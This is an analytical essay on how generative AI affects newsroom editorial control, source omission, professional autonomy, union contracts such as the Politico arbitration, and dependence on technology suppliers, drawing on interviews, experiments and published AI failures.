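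The interviews used here took place between 2023 and mid-to-late 2024, except for the American follow-ups in March 2025, so all of them predate the models available in late 2026. Journalists' low opinion of AI writing in those years is weak evidence of how they would judge the current models. Even then, they may have used AI more than they described. *Algorithms and Authors* cites an Associated Press survey of December 2023 in which nearly 70 per cent of newsroom staff said they used generative AI, for tasks including headlines, newsletters and even article drafts. When Perreault returned to his interviewees in 2025, they were using AI more. In *The AI turn in journalism*, Dodds, Zamith and Lewis (2025) judged that newsroom AI strategies had matured but were still far from forming a coherent professional framework, a more cautious view than Dodds took of the Dutch newsrooms.

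If journalists use AI more and more while still calling it only a tool, they may be controlling the change or merely describing each new stage in familiar words. Comparing successive versions of a newsroom's guidelines would help to show which. If each revision permits what staff had already begun to do, the guidelines are following practice, whereas a revision that stops staff from doing something that saves them time shows that someone is controlling the change.

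A few such refusals appear in the interviews. A Swiss media group director banned journalists from using ChatGPT because its answers were not fully reliable, and a Chinese legal channel did not let staff use it for certain reports in case confidential material leaked. These decisions are better evidence of control than statements about tools, but the organisations held that control and their journalists had to comply.

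## Editorial control: whether human approval governs what AI contributes

Newsroom guidelines typically let journalists use generative AI if a person approves the result. That approval establishes *formal responsibility*, meaning who will answer for the story. *Effective control* is harder to achieve, because an editor has it only if she can see the choices that shaped the story, has the time and knowledge to judge them, and can change them before publication.

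The editor who approved the model's report on the swimming pool vote was formally responsible for it but lacked effective control, because nothing in the draft indicated that the model had left out the school meals contract.

Editors did not have full control before AI either. An editor in 1990 who did not attend a council meeting relied on a reporter to choose what to leave out. But she could ask him what else had happened, and after a few years she knew which reporters might leave out budget details because the subject bored them. Supervising a model should therefore be compared with supervising a reporter, rather than with full control.

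### How judgment could pass to a model

Sorrentino and colleagues argue that editorial judgment is moving from journalists to language models without any policy or decision to hand it over. A busy editor might accept a suggested headline, for example, or a reporter might start from a suggested list of questions. In their account, as journalists repeat these choices, they gradually stop being authors and instead validate drafts. The review attributes this shift to six mechanisms, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

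*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An editor who would query a trainee's claim that the council's budget rose by 4 per cent may let the same figure pass in a model's draft because she assumes that computers are good at sums. Most of the research that Sorrentino and colleagues cite concerns automation in general, and some of it dates from the 1990s. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, an article on newsroom oversight, describes three newer studies of AI answers by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, with 1,372 participants. People adopted answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and using AI still raised their confidence. Editors might do better, since their job is to doubt what they read. The article has less evidence from newsrooms. It quotes the editor-in-chief of Nigeria's Media Trust Group, who complains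 that young staff "are not thinking a lot", but editors-in-chief made the same complaint before AI.

Editors may find a model harder to overrule when it behaves like a person. People tend to apply social rules to computers that behave socially, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. A chatbot that thanks the editor for her correction and politely defends its opening paragraph can seem more like a colleague than a spreadsheet does. This idea goes back to research from the 1990s on people's responses to computers and television, and nobody has shown how much it affects editing.

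*Imitation of house style* can encourage *assumed shared values*. Editors could once take a newspaper's style as a sign that the writer had learned its standards, since both usually came from the same training. A model can reproduce the style from a few examples or an instruction, and an editor who recognises her newspaper's voice may then assume that the draft also reflects its caution about naming victims. Developers commonly tune models by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and those raters often work outside the newsroom, so a model can sound like the newspaper without reflecting its editors' judgement about when to hold a story back. For the assumption of shared values, Sorrentino and colleagues cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who found that writing with an opinionated model shifted users' own views towards the model's. That should also worry a newsroom,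 but it is a different effect from an editor wrongly believing that the model already shares her values.

The model's *position in the workflow* matters because whoever writes the first draft sets the starting point. Rejecting or heavily revising a draft can take more effort than writing one, according to Sorrentino and colleagues, and experts who receive ready-made suggestions tend to produce fewer new ideas. This mechanism has the best supporting evidence from newsrooms. Earlier studies of audience metrics found that a measuring tool can change what journalists consider important. More recently, a Chinese reporter told researchers that she had stopped searching Google for background and now gets her first understanding of a story from ChatGPT and Claude.

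*Opacity* limits what an editor can find out. She can ask a model why it chose a source, but the answer is more generated text and may not describe how the model produced the draft. An answer such as "it ensures balance" may still make her feel that she has checked the choice. Sorrentino and colleagues call this pseudo-transparency. Research on decision-making with AI suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance, but most of it took place outside newsrooms.

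The review cites two works from 2025 for the claim that journalists already defer to systems they know to be unreliable, but only one, by Tomi Fischer, is specifically about journalists' workflows. Sorrentino and colleagues also treat the growing number of newsrooms that use AI for writing and analysis as a sign that the shift has become typical. This argument is weaker because an editor can use AI and still discard half of every draft. The mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how much editorial judgment they have shifted to AI.

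### Form, meaning and private tools

Cheng Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, published in November 2026. They interviewed 16 people in editorial, technical, management and legal jobs in Germany, China and Malaysia. The interviewees were generally willing to delegate a story's form (its length, language, format and tone) to AI, but wanted to keep control of its meaning, including the facts, interpretation and stance. They were less settled about who should decide which stories reach which readers, and some left that to publishers or platforms.

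The division makes sense for some changes. One German journalist adapted a report on music and recovery from surgery by mentioning Taylor Swift to younger listeners and Metallica to older ones. A model could swap the bands without changing the medical finding.

Other changes of wording alter the meaning. A producer at a German public broadcaster compared two ways of reporting on some shopkeepers. "They opened their shops again" is neutral, but "they could open their shops again" suggests that something had been stopping them, and a listener may conclude that someone had attacked them. Both sentences could be accurate, and a model told to vary only the wording could produce either. An editor who leaves the wording to a model therefore lets it change some of the meaning too, unless she compares the wording herself.

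Journalists also make choices about AI that their editors never see. Yu and colleagues describe people customizing general-purpose tools by choosing the model, instructions and source material. An editor and manager at a German public broadcaster used her own AI assistant because the approved one lacked features she needed. When she used it to draft replies to audience complaints, she had considerable control over the result because she gave the assistant detailed background, then checked and rewrote what it produced. Her employer had much less control, since such private arrangements can escape shared review.

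Private tools can also narrow a reporter's view without her noticing at first. The Chinese reporter once asked for research on a subject she had covered before, and the answer "consisted entirely of my own previous coverage". Another Chinese journalist found that models tended to agree with a proposed outline, and so told them to think beyond it. Yu and colleagues noticed that interviewees mostly treated such faults as problems of accuracy or craft, which they could fix by improving the instruction or checking the originals. These fixes work for faults a journalist has noticed, but they help less when an answer omits a point of view, because nothing in the answer shows that it is missing.

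### Sources that never reach the editor

To show where a source can drop out, Yu and colleagues separate four layers of AI-assisted research:

1. **Sources that exist**, including people nobody has interviewed and local knowledge that is not online.
2. **Sources the system can retrieve**, which depends on language, login barriers and what search tools have indexed.
3. **Sources the system presents** in its answer, which depends on the model and on how the user phrases the question.
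4. **Sources the journalist uses** in the story.

An editor who reads the finished draft sees only what remained at the fourth layer. She can check every quotation in the draft and still not learn that a relevant investigation existed.

On 31 October 2026, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3, all with access to the web. One question concerned a German food plant's permit to extract groundwater, which the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV had reported on. GPT-6 and Claude could not find the figures, and Gemini wrongly gave an expiry date of 2040 and a limit of 450,000 cubic metres. When the researchers supplied a link to the article, all three correctly gave 2042 and 1.3 million cubic metres a year. The article had already been available, so the source was lost between the second layer and the third.

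AI systems can omit details even when they find the right source. A study of the 2023 heat waves in northern China estimated 1,036 excess deaths in its main analysis and 1,308 in a supplementary one. Researchers testing three AI systems asked specifically for the supplementary estimate. All three systems referred to the study's main findings, but none gave the supplementary figure. When given a link, only GPT-6 provided it.

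These examples were chosen to show how sources can go missing, and Yu and colleagues did not run the same questions through an ordinary search engine. Reporters also miss sources when they work without AI. The German editor with the private assistant thought AI could widen the choice of experts, because journalists tend to call the same ones. The tests therefore do not establish whether AI makes the news narrower overall. They do show that checking a draft for accuracy is a poor way to find what is missing from it, and that a reporter who already knows of a source can get much better work from a model than one who relies on it to find sources.

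### Why an editor cannot review a thousand versions

Newsrooms can also use AI to rewrite a story for different readers after an editor has approved it. One interviewee already made ten short versions of a master article and checked each for accuracy. A manager at a German broadcaster was thinking about "a thousand versions or a thousand users" and doubted that journalists could read every version.

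Yu and colleagues tested what information such versions keep. They had four models rewrite 12 published articles, four each from Germany, Australia and China, for five audiences, such as young people who get their news on social media, older radio listeners and specialists. Each model did every rewrite twice, once with a basic instruction and once with an instruction not to change the facts, attributions or degree of certainty, which produced 480 versions. A researcher and a journalist had identified two to four pieces of information in each article that readers needed in order to understand it.

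No version left out so much that the main idea changed, but on average the versions kept only about 75 per cent of the essential information, ranging from 71 to 80 per cent depending on the model. The explicit instruction to preserve meaning raised retention by 3 to 9 percentage points. In a German report on converting vacant buildings into affordable housing, a version for young readers omitted the fact that safety requirements would remain in force, while a version for readers with intermediate German kept it.

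Different readers may also miss different essential facts. To measure the distance between two versions, the researchers divided the number of essential facts they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them, then subtracted the result from one. Suppose an article has four essential facts, and one version keeps the first three while another keeps the last three. Each retains 75 per cent, but they share only two of the four facts, so the distance between them is 0.5. In the experiment, the average distance was between 0.21 and 0.29, depending on the model.

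The 75 per cent figure shows that approving the original does not guarantee that readers will get what the editor thought essential. It does not show that models cut stories worse than people do, because Yu and colleagues did not ask journalists to write versions for comparison, and none of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026. The English and German versions had to fit into 120 to 180 words, and a journalist cutting a long article to that length would drop things too.

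If an editor needed two minutes to compare each 150-word version of a story with the original, she would need more than 33 hours to check a thousand versions. If the software writes a version only when a reader opens the page, she cannot approve it in advance.

She could read a sample instead. If 20 of the thousand versions contain a serious error and she reads 50 at random, there is still about a 35 per cent chance that she will see none of the 20. If only one version is wrong, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, even though the person it defames will find it easily.

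An editor could also list the facts that every version must contain and have software block any version that lacks one. Writing the list would take a few minutes and give the editor more control over meaning than reading 50 versions would. But the software that Yu and colleagues used to detect missing facts agreed with human judgments in 91 per cent of 103 cases. At that rate, checking four facts in each of a thousand versions would produce about 350 judgments that a person would dispute. The check would also miss "could open", because no fact is missing from that sentence.

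### Published failures and who answered for them

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a 64-page summer guide that recommended 15 books. Ten of the titles and descriptions were false. In *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, Belshaw quotes an apology in which Melissa Bell, who runs the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, wrote that "at every step in the process, people made choices to allow this to happen."

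A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had generated the list with AI. He said he normally checked such material but had not this time, according to Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025). He supplied the guide to King Features, a Hearst company, which sold it to newspapers without catching the invented books. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* reports that nobody at Chicago Public Media reviewed the guide because the company assumed King Features had an editorial process. The newspaper's circulation department had arranged the deal to save money, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. A book podcaster noticed the error after publication.

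The newspaper first said that the guide was not editorial content and that its newsroom had not approved it, in a statement quoted in Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List*. The statement was accurate, but readers had found the guide inside their newspaper. Bell later said that failing to tell them where it came from was as unacceptable as the errors. King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia because he had not disclosed his use of AI, eWeek reports. Bell counted her own quick approval of the deal among five human mistakes, and her company said it would require editorial review of such material.

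The summer list received little human oversight, since no *Sun-Times* editor had approved the books, yet people often cite it as a case of oversight failing. Anyone who had looked up a few of the titles would have stopped publication, so the case is a good argument for requiring approval. It is much weaker evidence of how well approval works when an editor reads the draft and the error is harder to spot.

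The media scholar Mike Ananny, in a 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, collects earlier failures. *Sports Illustrated* ran articles under the names and faces of reporters who did not exist, and blamed an outside supplier. The newspaper company Gannett paused its use of AI software after publishing a football report with a placeholder where the winning team's mascot should have been, an error that one reading would have caught. At the German magazine *Die Aktuelle*, by contrast, the editor-in-chief published an AI-generated "interview" with the racing driver Michael Schumacher as if it were real, and the magazine dismissed the editor. A rule requiring an editor's approval would not have stopped that article, because the editor-in-chief had chosen to run it.

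All these failures were discovered because somebody could show that a book, a reporter or an interview was invented, or because the error was visible on the page. An omitted contract is much harder to notice. Ananny similarly argues that when journalists accept AI suggestions as "good enough", their work may get worse without containing an error that calls for a correction. A list of failures also cannot show that AI has made news less accurate, because errors were already common. Ananny cites a review of studies from 1936 to 2005 that found mistakes in 41 to 61 per cent of newspaper articles.

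Sorrentino and colleagues warn of *responsibility gaps*, in which nobody can attribute a harm to anyone in particular because many people and systems contributed to it. The *Sun-Times* case had many contributors, but Bell could still list what each of them did wrong. A gap is more likely when a relevant source never appears in a model's answer. The reporter can then check everything she received, and the editor can approve an accurate story, without either of them knowing that a source was left out.

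Blame can also fall too heavily on one person. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where someone close to an accident absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Yu and colleagues found signs of this in their interviews. One journalist described a woman who had to leave her position over an AI-generated image in a news report. The journalist thought this was right because "we own our stories", but also pitied her because she had been busy and stressed. A junior Chinese journalist said that, on their pay, they could verify "only so far". The German editor with the private assistant thought management should answer for AI errors unless staff had been negligent or had ignored procedures. Her exception could leave much of the risk with people who use unapproved tools because the approved ones are inadequate.

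### How newsrooms redesigned oversight in 2026

For the Reuters Institute article, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. She found three broad approaches. Some newsrooms had no formal policy, and journalists used tools such as ChatGPT. Others had principles, committees and a rule that a person must review AI output. A few larger organisations, including the BBC, the Finnish broadcaster YLE and Czech Television, employed staff to oversee the responsible use of AI. Almost every newsroom still treated human review as its main safeguard, but many found it under strain.

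Part of the strain is workload. Annika Ruoranen, formerly in charge of responsible AI at YLE, said she had to ask middle managers with already full days to take on AI governance. At the Indian news organisation Scroll, editors grew tired from reading AI-assisted work so closely, even when they would have been comfortable publishing similar work made without AI. Scroll responded by limiting how much of it staff must review. This modest reform takes account of editors' limited attention, but it also reduces the savings AI can bring, which may make it unpopular elsewhere. In a survey of 448 newsrooms that Sharma cites, time saved was the most common measure of success with AI.

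Other organisations are looking for faults across many texts at once. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gives the example of translation software that uses male pronouns too often, which an editor could detect across 10,000 articles but not from one. Kasper Lindskow of the Danish publisher JP/Politikens also wants people to review both individual items and patterns across AI output. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review of research, found that newsroom policies are poorly equipped to deal with subtle bias in tools from outside suppliers, a gap that checking for patterns could fill. Such checks will not reliably catch a single false accusation, however, so somebody still has to read the stories that could do serious harm.

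A newsroom that cannot approve each answer can restrict the sources the system uses. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, runs a chatbot that uses selected official sources and its own journalism. The supplier runs regular automated tests, and Factchequeado's staff evaluate the chatbot every two weeks. Its editors exercise their judgment mainly when they choose the sources. If they leave out something important, the chatbot may answer accurately from an incomplete collection for months.

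Sannuta Raghu, Scroll's head of AI product, has gone further with a system called the News Atom, which labels each sentence of a story with its source, whom it quotes and its editorial context. In principle, software could use the labels to check whether a shortened version has dropped a qualification or changed who said what. This would help when one story has a thousand versions, provided rewriting preserves the labels, but it cannot make up for a source that no reporter found. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is exploring whether the News Atom could become a data standard.

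Editors disagree about how specific their rules should be. In a collection of advice published by Columbia Journalism Review, Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, recommends principles because detailed rules and lists of approved models quickly become outdated. He is right about the lists. But a principle of human oversight does not specify how many drafts an editor can read in a day before she starts missing mistakes, whereas Scroll at least sets a limit. Yu and colleagues also recommend that newsrooms review the instructions and settings journalists reuse, though they admit that employers could abuse these reviews to monitor individual staff.

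It is too early to say how well most of these reforms work, and the evidence depends too heavily on their designers' own accounts. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees responsible AI at Czech Television, points out that it is easy "not to open the citation snippets" in an AI answer and to end up with an almost finished article. A record of an editor's approval would look the same whether or not the editor had opened them. The number of drafts that editors reject is also ambiguous, since a low number could mean that the software is good or that editors are too tired to check carefully.

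A newsroom could test whether its editors control what AI contributes by planting errors in drafts before review, counting how many the editors catch, and removing the rest before publication. The errors should include a wrong figure, a misleading verb and the omission of an important item on a council agenda. Repeating the test with ten drafts a day and then with forty would show how much the editors' control depends on their workload. Giving half of the editors the agenda as well as the draft would show how much it depends on access to the source.

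## Professional autonomy: journalists, employers and technology suppliers

Professional autonomy is the freedom of practitioners to set and apply their own standards, even against the wishes of employers, clients and suppliers. An editor has it if she can keep her job after refusing to approve drafts she has had no time to check. If she catches more errors when she reviews ten drafts a day than when she reviews forty, it matters who sets the number. Usually a manager sets it with a budget in mind, and a technology company has already decided how the drafting software will behave.

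### Practitioners, managers and markets

In *Professionalism*, the American sociologist Eliot Freidson (2001) contrasted three ways of controlling work. Consumers control it in a free market, managers control it in a bureaucracy, and specialised workers control their own work under professionalism, which Freidson called the third logic. Like Weber's types of authority, these are pure forms that real workplaces mix.

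Suppose a newspaper has to decide whether to send a reporter to a three-hour council meeting. If it goes by readers' clicks, it sends nobody, because few people opened last month's council report. A manager might choose to run the recording through a language model because that costs less than the reporter's evening. An experienced editor might send the reporter anyway, because she thinks a newspaper should look into contracts that a council awards without competition, even if few people read the result. Most newsrooms weigh all three considerations, and professional autonomy depends on whose view prevails when they conflict.

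Journalists are employees in an occupation that anyone may enter, so they have never had full control over their work in Freidson's sense. But Freidson thought that attacks on professions threatened their members' ethical independence more than their privileges. By ethical independence he meant the freedom to resist when others use professionals' knowledge only for profit and efficiency. A reporter could similarly keep her press card, salary and byline but lose the power to stop an unchecked story from being published.

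A news organisation can keep its authority while its journalists lose theirs. A newspaper's owner can publish text under the paper's name that no journalist has seen, and the organisation keeps its authority as long as readers go on accepting what they read. The journalists lose the right to make decisions about that text, but they may still share the blame if it is wrong.

### Who decides on AI, and who resists

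The consultancy FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, surveyed 448 people in newsrooms in 86 countries about what was holding back AI. Mayhew (2026), in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*, reports that 61 per cent cited a lack of technical skills or AI expertise, 52 per cent cited cultural resistance or scepticism, and 45 per cent cited unclear uses or strategic direction. Sixty-one per cent of newsrooms offered no formal training in new skills.

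Many of the respondents were editorial leaders, so the figure for resistance partly reflects editors' views of their staff. FT Strategies also sells advice to publishers, and the article was partner content. Still, the survey's explanation was critical of management, finding that people outside the newsroom too often set the vision for AI and that few newsrooms had dedicated editorial roles for it. Sorrentino and colleagues likewise describe adoption as mostly top-down and led by vendors, with journalists seldom involved in designing the systems. The survey recommends involving journalists, but Sorrentino and colleagues warn that this can be a token exercise if the people consulted cannot change the outcome.

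Managers have a reasonable case against some resistance. A reporter who refuses to try transcription software may spend an afternoon typing up an interview when she could be doing another one, and readers get less reporting. But "resistance" can also mean that a journalist has tried a tool and found it poor. A survey could count Nicole Blanchard of the *Idaho Statesman* as either an enthusiast or a sceptic. She is a union steward and one of the "AI champions" whom McClatchy, an American chain of about thirty newsrooms, appoints to encourage their colleagues. She was delighted when AI helped her list every guest on a podcast that had interviewed Idaho's governor, but she said in CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) that she had "not found a whole lot that's super useful".

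### Where the saved time goes

Managers often say that AI will free journalists to do more reporting. The American broadcaster Scripps uses it to turn broadcast scripts into web articles and to help organise streaming newscasts. According to Aspen Digital, the company says it wants more reporters and more local coverage. The newspaper company Gannett advertised for an AI-assisted sports reporter, paying $21.64 to $38.70 an hour. It told Awful Announcing, a sports media site, that AI let it expand coverage and gave its journalists time for more in-depth work. McClatchy, by contrast, closed its national news team in November 2025 while introducing AI across its newsrooms.

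The evidence on both sides is weak. Scripps and Gannett were describing what they intended to do. McClatchy's cuts coincided with its AI tools, but newspapers had been closing desks for years before they had language models, and McClatchy may have closed this one anyway. Payroll records from before and after the companies adopted AI would be better evidence than company promises or staff fears.

Even a generous employer would not guarantee journalists' autonomy. If Scripps hires twenty more reporters with the money it saves, its managers can reverse the decision when advertising falls. Journalists who want a say need a commitment that binds the employer, which in the United States usually means a union contract.

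### The arbitration at Politico

The clearest test so far took place at Politico, a political news company owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. Its journalists and those of its sister title E&E News belong to the PEN Guild, a unit of the NewsGuild, the main American journalists' union. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), their first contract, ratified in 2024, required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduced AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

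The dispute was about two products:

- **Live Summaries** covered the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Politico put the summaries near the top of its homepage without human editing, and left them uncorrected despite factual errors. Before the hearing, the union alleged in NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* that one of them used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's own stylebook bars.
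- **Capitol AI Report-Builder** produced 500-word policy reports for subscribers to Politico's professional service. The reports had headlines and cited journalists' bylined articles, but no editor reviewed them.

The union filed grievances in August 2024, and the case went to arbitration the following July. Roush (2025), in *Politico, E&E News union gear up for AI fight*, quotes the union's chair describing the notice rule as covering technology that would "materially and substantively impact" her members' duties. One difficulty was that no journalist needed to operate Report-Builder, so a company could argue that a product its engineers built for subscribers had no such impact.

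Politico's management made a related argument, that the newsroom's standards did not apply to Report-Builder. At the hearing, a lawyer asked the deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, whether he would publish some of the tool's faulty output as articles. He said he would not, because it did "not reflect reality". But *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) reports that Schatz also placed the tool "outside the newsroom", because the product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its reports.

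If the arbitrator had agreed with Politico, the company could have sold reports based on its reporters' work under its own name without having to meet their standards. Subscribers would have been relying on a reputation that journalists had earned but could no longer protect. On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that both products violated the contract because Politico had not given notice, bargained or provided human oversight.

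He also said that AI, "as used in these instances", was not yet as accurate and reliable as human work. That part of the ruling may not last, because the software has improved much since 2024. The duty to give notice should last longer, because it would apply even to a tool that made no mistakes.

The two sides then negotiated a remedy for several months. In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Most of what is public about the ruling comes from the union, which naturally quoted the passages that most favoured its case, but the closure of both products is hard to see as anything but a defeat for management.

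The victory was narrower than the union's word "resounding" suggests. The contract gave journalists the right to be told about new tools and bargain over them, but not to choose them. The ruling came fifteen months after the first grievances, long after the convention and the debate, so the journalists prevented a repeat of the summaries but could not stop the original ones. The contract's AI article also did not guarantee the size of the newsroom. The union said it represented more than 270 journalists in December 2025 and more than 225 when it announced the closures, though it did not connect the change with AI.

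### What other contracts leave to employers

News unions began bargaining seriously over AI in 2023. That year, Digiday reported, Associated Press staff won a three-year contract with some protections. By late 2026 the results varied widely, and most gave journalists less protection than Politico's staff had.

Journalists at three small newspapers in Skagit County, Washington, went on strike for three days in July 2026. Fletcher (2026), in *Skagit News Workers settle for deal*, reports that their new contract obliges the owner, Adams MultiMedia, to tell them when it changes its rules on AI and to negotiate over the effects if the union asks. The company can still change the rules whenever it likes. Once it has, bargaining over the effects might win retraining or severance pay for a copy editor whose work the software has taken over. One reporter called the result "a good compromise", though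 weaker than he had hoped.

*Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that the newspaper agreed not to use AI to interview sources or write stories, while the union complained that copy editors and photographers had no protection. This follows the familiar division between high and low journalism. Economising on copy editors would also be awkward, because they do much of the checking that newsrooms offer as their safeguard against AI errors.

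The dispute at McClatchy was over the wording of stories. A reporter at the *Tacoma News Tribune* wrote a light feature about a golden retriever that rides in a motorcycle sidecar. Some weeks later, his colleagues found a rewritten version on the same website, without his byline. Kristine Sherred, the paper's food reporter, told CJR that this was "a test that was happening with our work" and that nobody had told them about it. Staff also noticed that AI-driven testing was moving stories around the homepage.

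In negotiations, McClatchy agreed not to use generative AI for newsgathering, such as interviewing sources or requesting public records. But it struck out a sentence requiring human direction and review of any content "created by Generative AI", and suggested adding "substantially" before "created". A reporter found Buddy and wrote the first version, so under that wording a company could argue that AI had not *substantially* created the second one and that nobody had to review it. As of January 2026 McClatchy had also refused to write an AI ethics policy into the contract. Its *Miami Herald* did have a policy. A union member in Idaho thought it "not necessarily terrible", but objected that the company could change it at any time.

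McClatchy journalists cannot bargain as one group, even though the company makes policy for all its papers, so results can differ from paper to paper. Staff at its *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania won a first contract with AI protections less than four months after forming a union, and one organiser thanked McClatchy for bargaining in good faith, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract*.

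In all these disputes management acted first, and journalists tried to limit what it could do. Most American journalists cannot do this through a union contract. CJR cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union, and a further 41 per cent would have joined one if they could. The disputes were all American, and journalists in countries with different labour laws may have other ways to influence their employers.

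### Dependence on technology companies

McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent, the tool that rewrote the story about Buddy, runs on Anthropic's model Claude, according to Phillips in *AI, meet CBA*. The story therefore involved a technology supplier as well as an employer, and some scholars think such suppliers are a greater long-term threat to journalists' autonomy than employers are.

Sorrentino and colleagues use the term "external migration of authority" for the movement of authority to companies that supply AI systems, computing infrastructure and distribution channels. Newsrooms cannot match these companies' money, technical staff or models, and a newsroom that builds its routines around their products finds it hard to stop using them.

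Model developers, cloud companies and news platforms influence news organisations in different ways. A developer decides which topics its model refuses to write about and how the model handles conflicting sources. If the developer replaces the model, a newspaper's summaries may change overnight even though no editor has edited the instructions. A cloud company, which rents out computing power and storage, can raise its prices once switching providers has become expensive. A platform that distributes news decides which readers see a story.

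Newspapers depended on platforms for readers long before ChatGPT. The media researcher Felix Simon argues that AI extends this dependence from distributing the news to producing it. Kuai and Karlsson, who draw on Simon's work, add that journalists, engineers, managers and platform companies may cooperate on the same AI system with different goals, and that they do not cooperate as equals.

Newspapers can depend on outside suppliers without losing authority. For a century they relied on paper mills and telephone companies, which had no say in what went on the front page. News agencies are a closer comparison to AI developers, because a local paper that took its foreign news from an agency also accepted the agency's choice of what to cover. But an agency employs journalists, issues corrections and answers for its reports. A model's developer makes some choices that affect the news but does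 not offer to answer for any particular story. Of the three parts of editorial authority, the developer gains a share of the decision rights and leaves the responsibility with the newspaper.

It is unclear how large that share is. The story about Buddy is much better evidence of an employer's power than a supplier's, because McClatchy, not Anthropic, decided to rewrite it, publish the new version on the same site and leave its reporters to find out for themselves. Suppliers may have more influence on managers' habits. Elvex, whose AI tools McClatchy encourages its staff to use, boasts in a case study that McClatchy employees now ask, "Could that be done with AI?" Elvex profits when they ask this, whereas an editor might first ask whether the story was worth doing.

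### Licences and lawsuits

Technology companies also need news organisations' articles to train their models and to draw on for answers. This gives some publishers bargaining power. They can sell licences or sue for copyright infringement, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Both options work best for a publisher with a large archive, a steady supply of original reporting and money for lawyers. A weekly newspaper may produce articles that no one else has, but withholding them would matter to few developers.

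A good AI licensing deal strengthens a news company but may not benefit its journalists. At Reuters, where nearly 300 union members had been working under an expired contract since December 2025, journalists asked for a share of the profits from AI licensing. Management refused, according to NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). It also rejected the union's terms for human oversight of AI-generated content and compensation for people who might lose their jobs to AI. In November 2026, nearly 96 per cent of the members took part in a strike authorisation vote, and 94 per cent of them voted yes.

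Three weeks later the two sides reached a tentative agreement that would raise wages by 12 per cent over three years and set new guardrails on AI (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*). The threat of a strike evidently helped, though AI was one of several grievances and pay was at least as prominent.

Journalists want more than money from these deals. The researchers Ananny and Karr, whom CJR quotes, found that workers also seek limits on the use of their names, likenesses and content, and the right to opt out of AI training. A reporter with that right could keep her articles out of a model even if her employer wanted to sell them. The right would give her some of the independence that Freidson thought professionals were in danger of losing, and make the archive less valuable to her employer.

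### Large and small newsrooms

Large news organisations can resist suppliers in more ways because they can employ engineers, test competing models and negotiate terms, while small newsrooms usually accept a product as supplied. Sorrentino and colleagues therefore expect vulnerability to vary with size. Kuai and Karlsson similarly argue that elite news organisations are more likely to have access to AI and to set the standards for its use.

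A company's strength does not necessarily make its journalists independent. Reuters can bargain with AI developers in a way that the *Skagit Valley Herald* cannot, yet its staff still had to threaten a strike to get AI terms from the company. Ownership matters as much as size. The *Herald* is a small paper whose AI rules come from a company in Minnesota. An independent paper of the same size would be just as weak against a technology supplier, but its editor could quickly drop a tool she disliked.

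Cheaper models could make newspapers less dependent on technology suppliers. If several companies sell software of similar quality, a newspaper can switch when one raises its prices, provided it has not built everything around a single product. An open model, which anyone can download, could reduce dependence further. The newspaper can run it on its own computers, keep confidential documents in-house and continue using the same version after the developer has moved to a newer one. But someone has to install and maintain it, and most respondents to the FT Strategies survey said their newsrooms lacked technical skills. An open model also does not change distribution, since readers may still find the news through a platform or ask a chatbot instead.

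The smallest outlets may gain more from AI than they lose. A two-person newsroom that has never been able to cover the council can use AI to transcribe every meeting, search the records for repeated contracts and translate the results for readers who speak another language. Kuai and Karlsson allow that AI may help less established journalists to rise, if they can get access to it and use it in ways that others in the field accept. No reporter in this newsroom loses control of the council beat, because nobody was covering it before. But the outlet now depends on a supplier for work it could not otherwise do, and the coverage may stop if the price doubles.

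## Chatbots as a competing source and judge of news

A resident who wants to know why the council is closing the swimming pool can ask a chatbot instead of opening the local newspaper. The chatbot turns her question into one or more web searches, picks a few of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them, usually with links. Those pages may include the newspaper's report, along with the council's press release and a campaign group's website. An editor still chose to cover the vote and what to lead with, but those choices no longer determine what the resident reads. She may learn the result of the vote and the cost of repairs without noticing which newspaper uncovered them.

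Search engines and social media had already taken over much of the distribution of news, but they mostly showed a headline and a link, and anyone who wanted the story had to open it. A chatbot rewrites the story, which lets it take on three roles:

- **Delivering news** is telling people what happened, for example that the council voted seven to five to close the pool.
- **Interpreting news** is explaining what it means, such as how much the council will save and whether the swimming club could run the pool itself.
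- **Judging news sources** is advising people whom to believe, for instance when the newspaper and the campaign group disagree about the cost of repairs.

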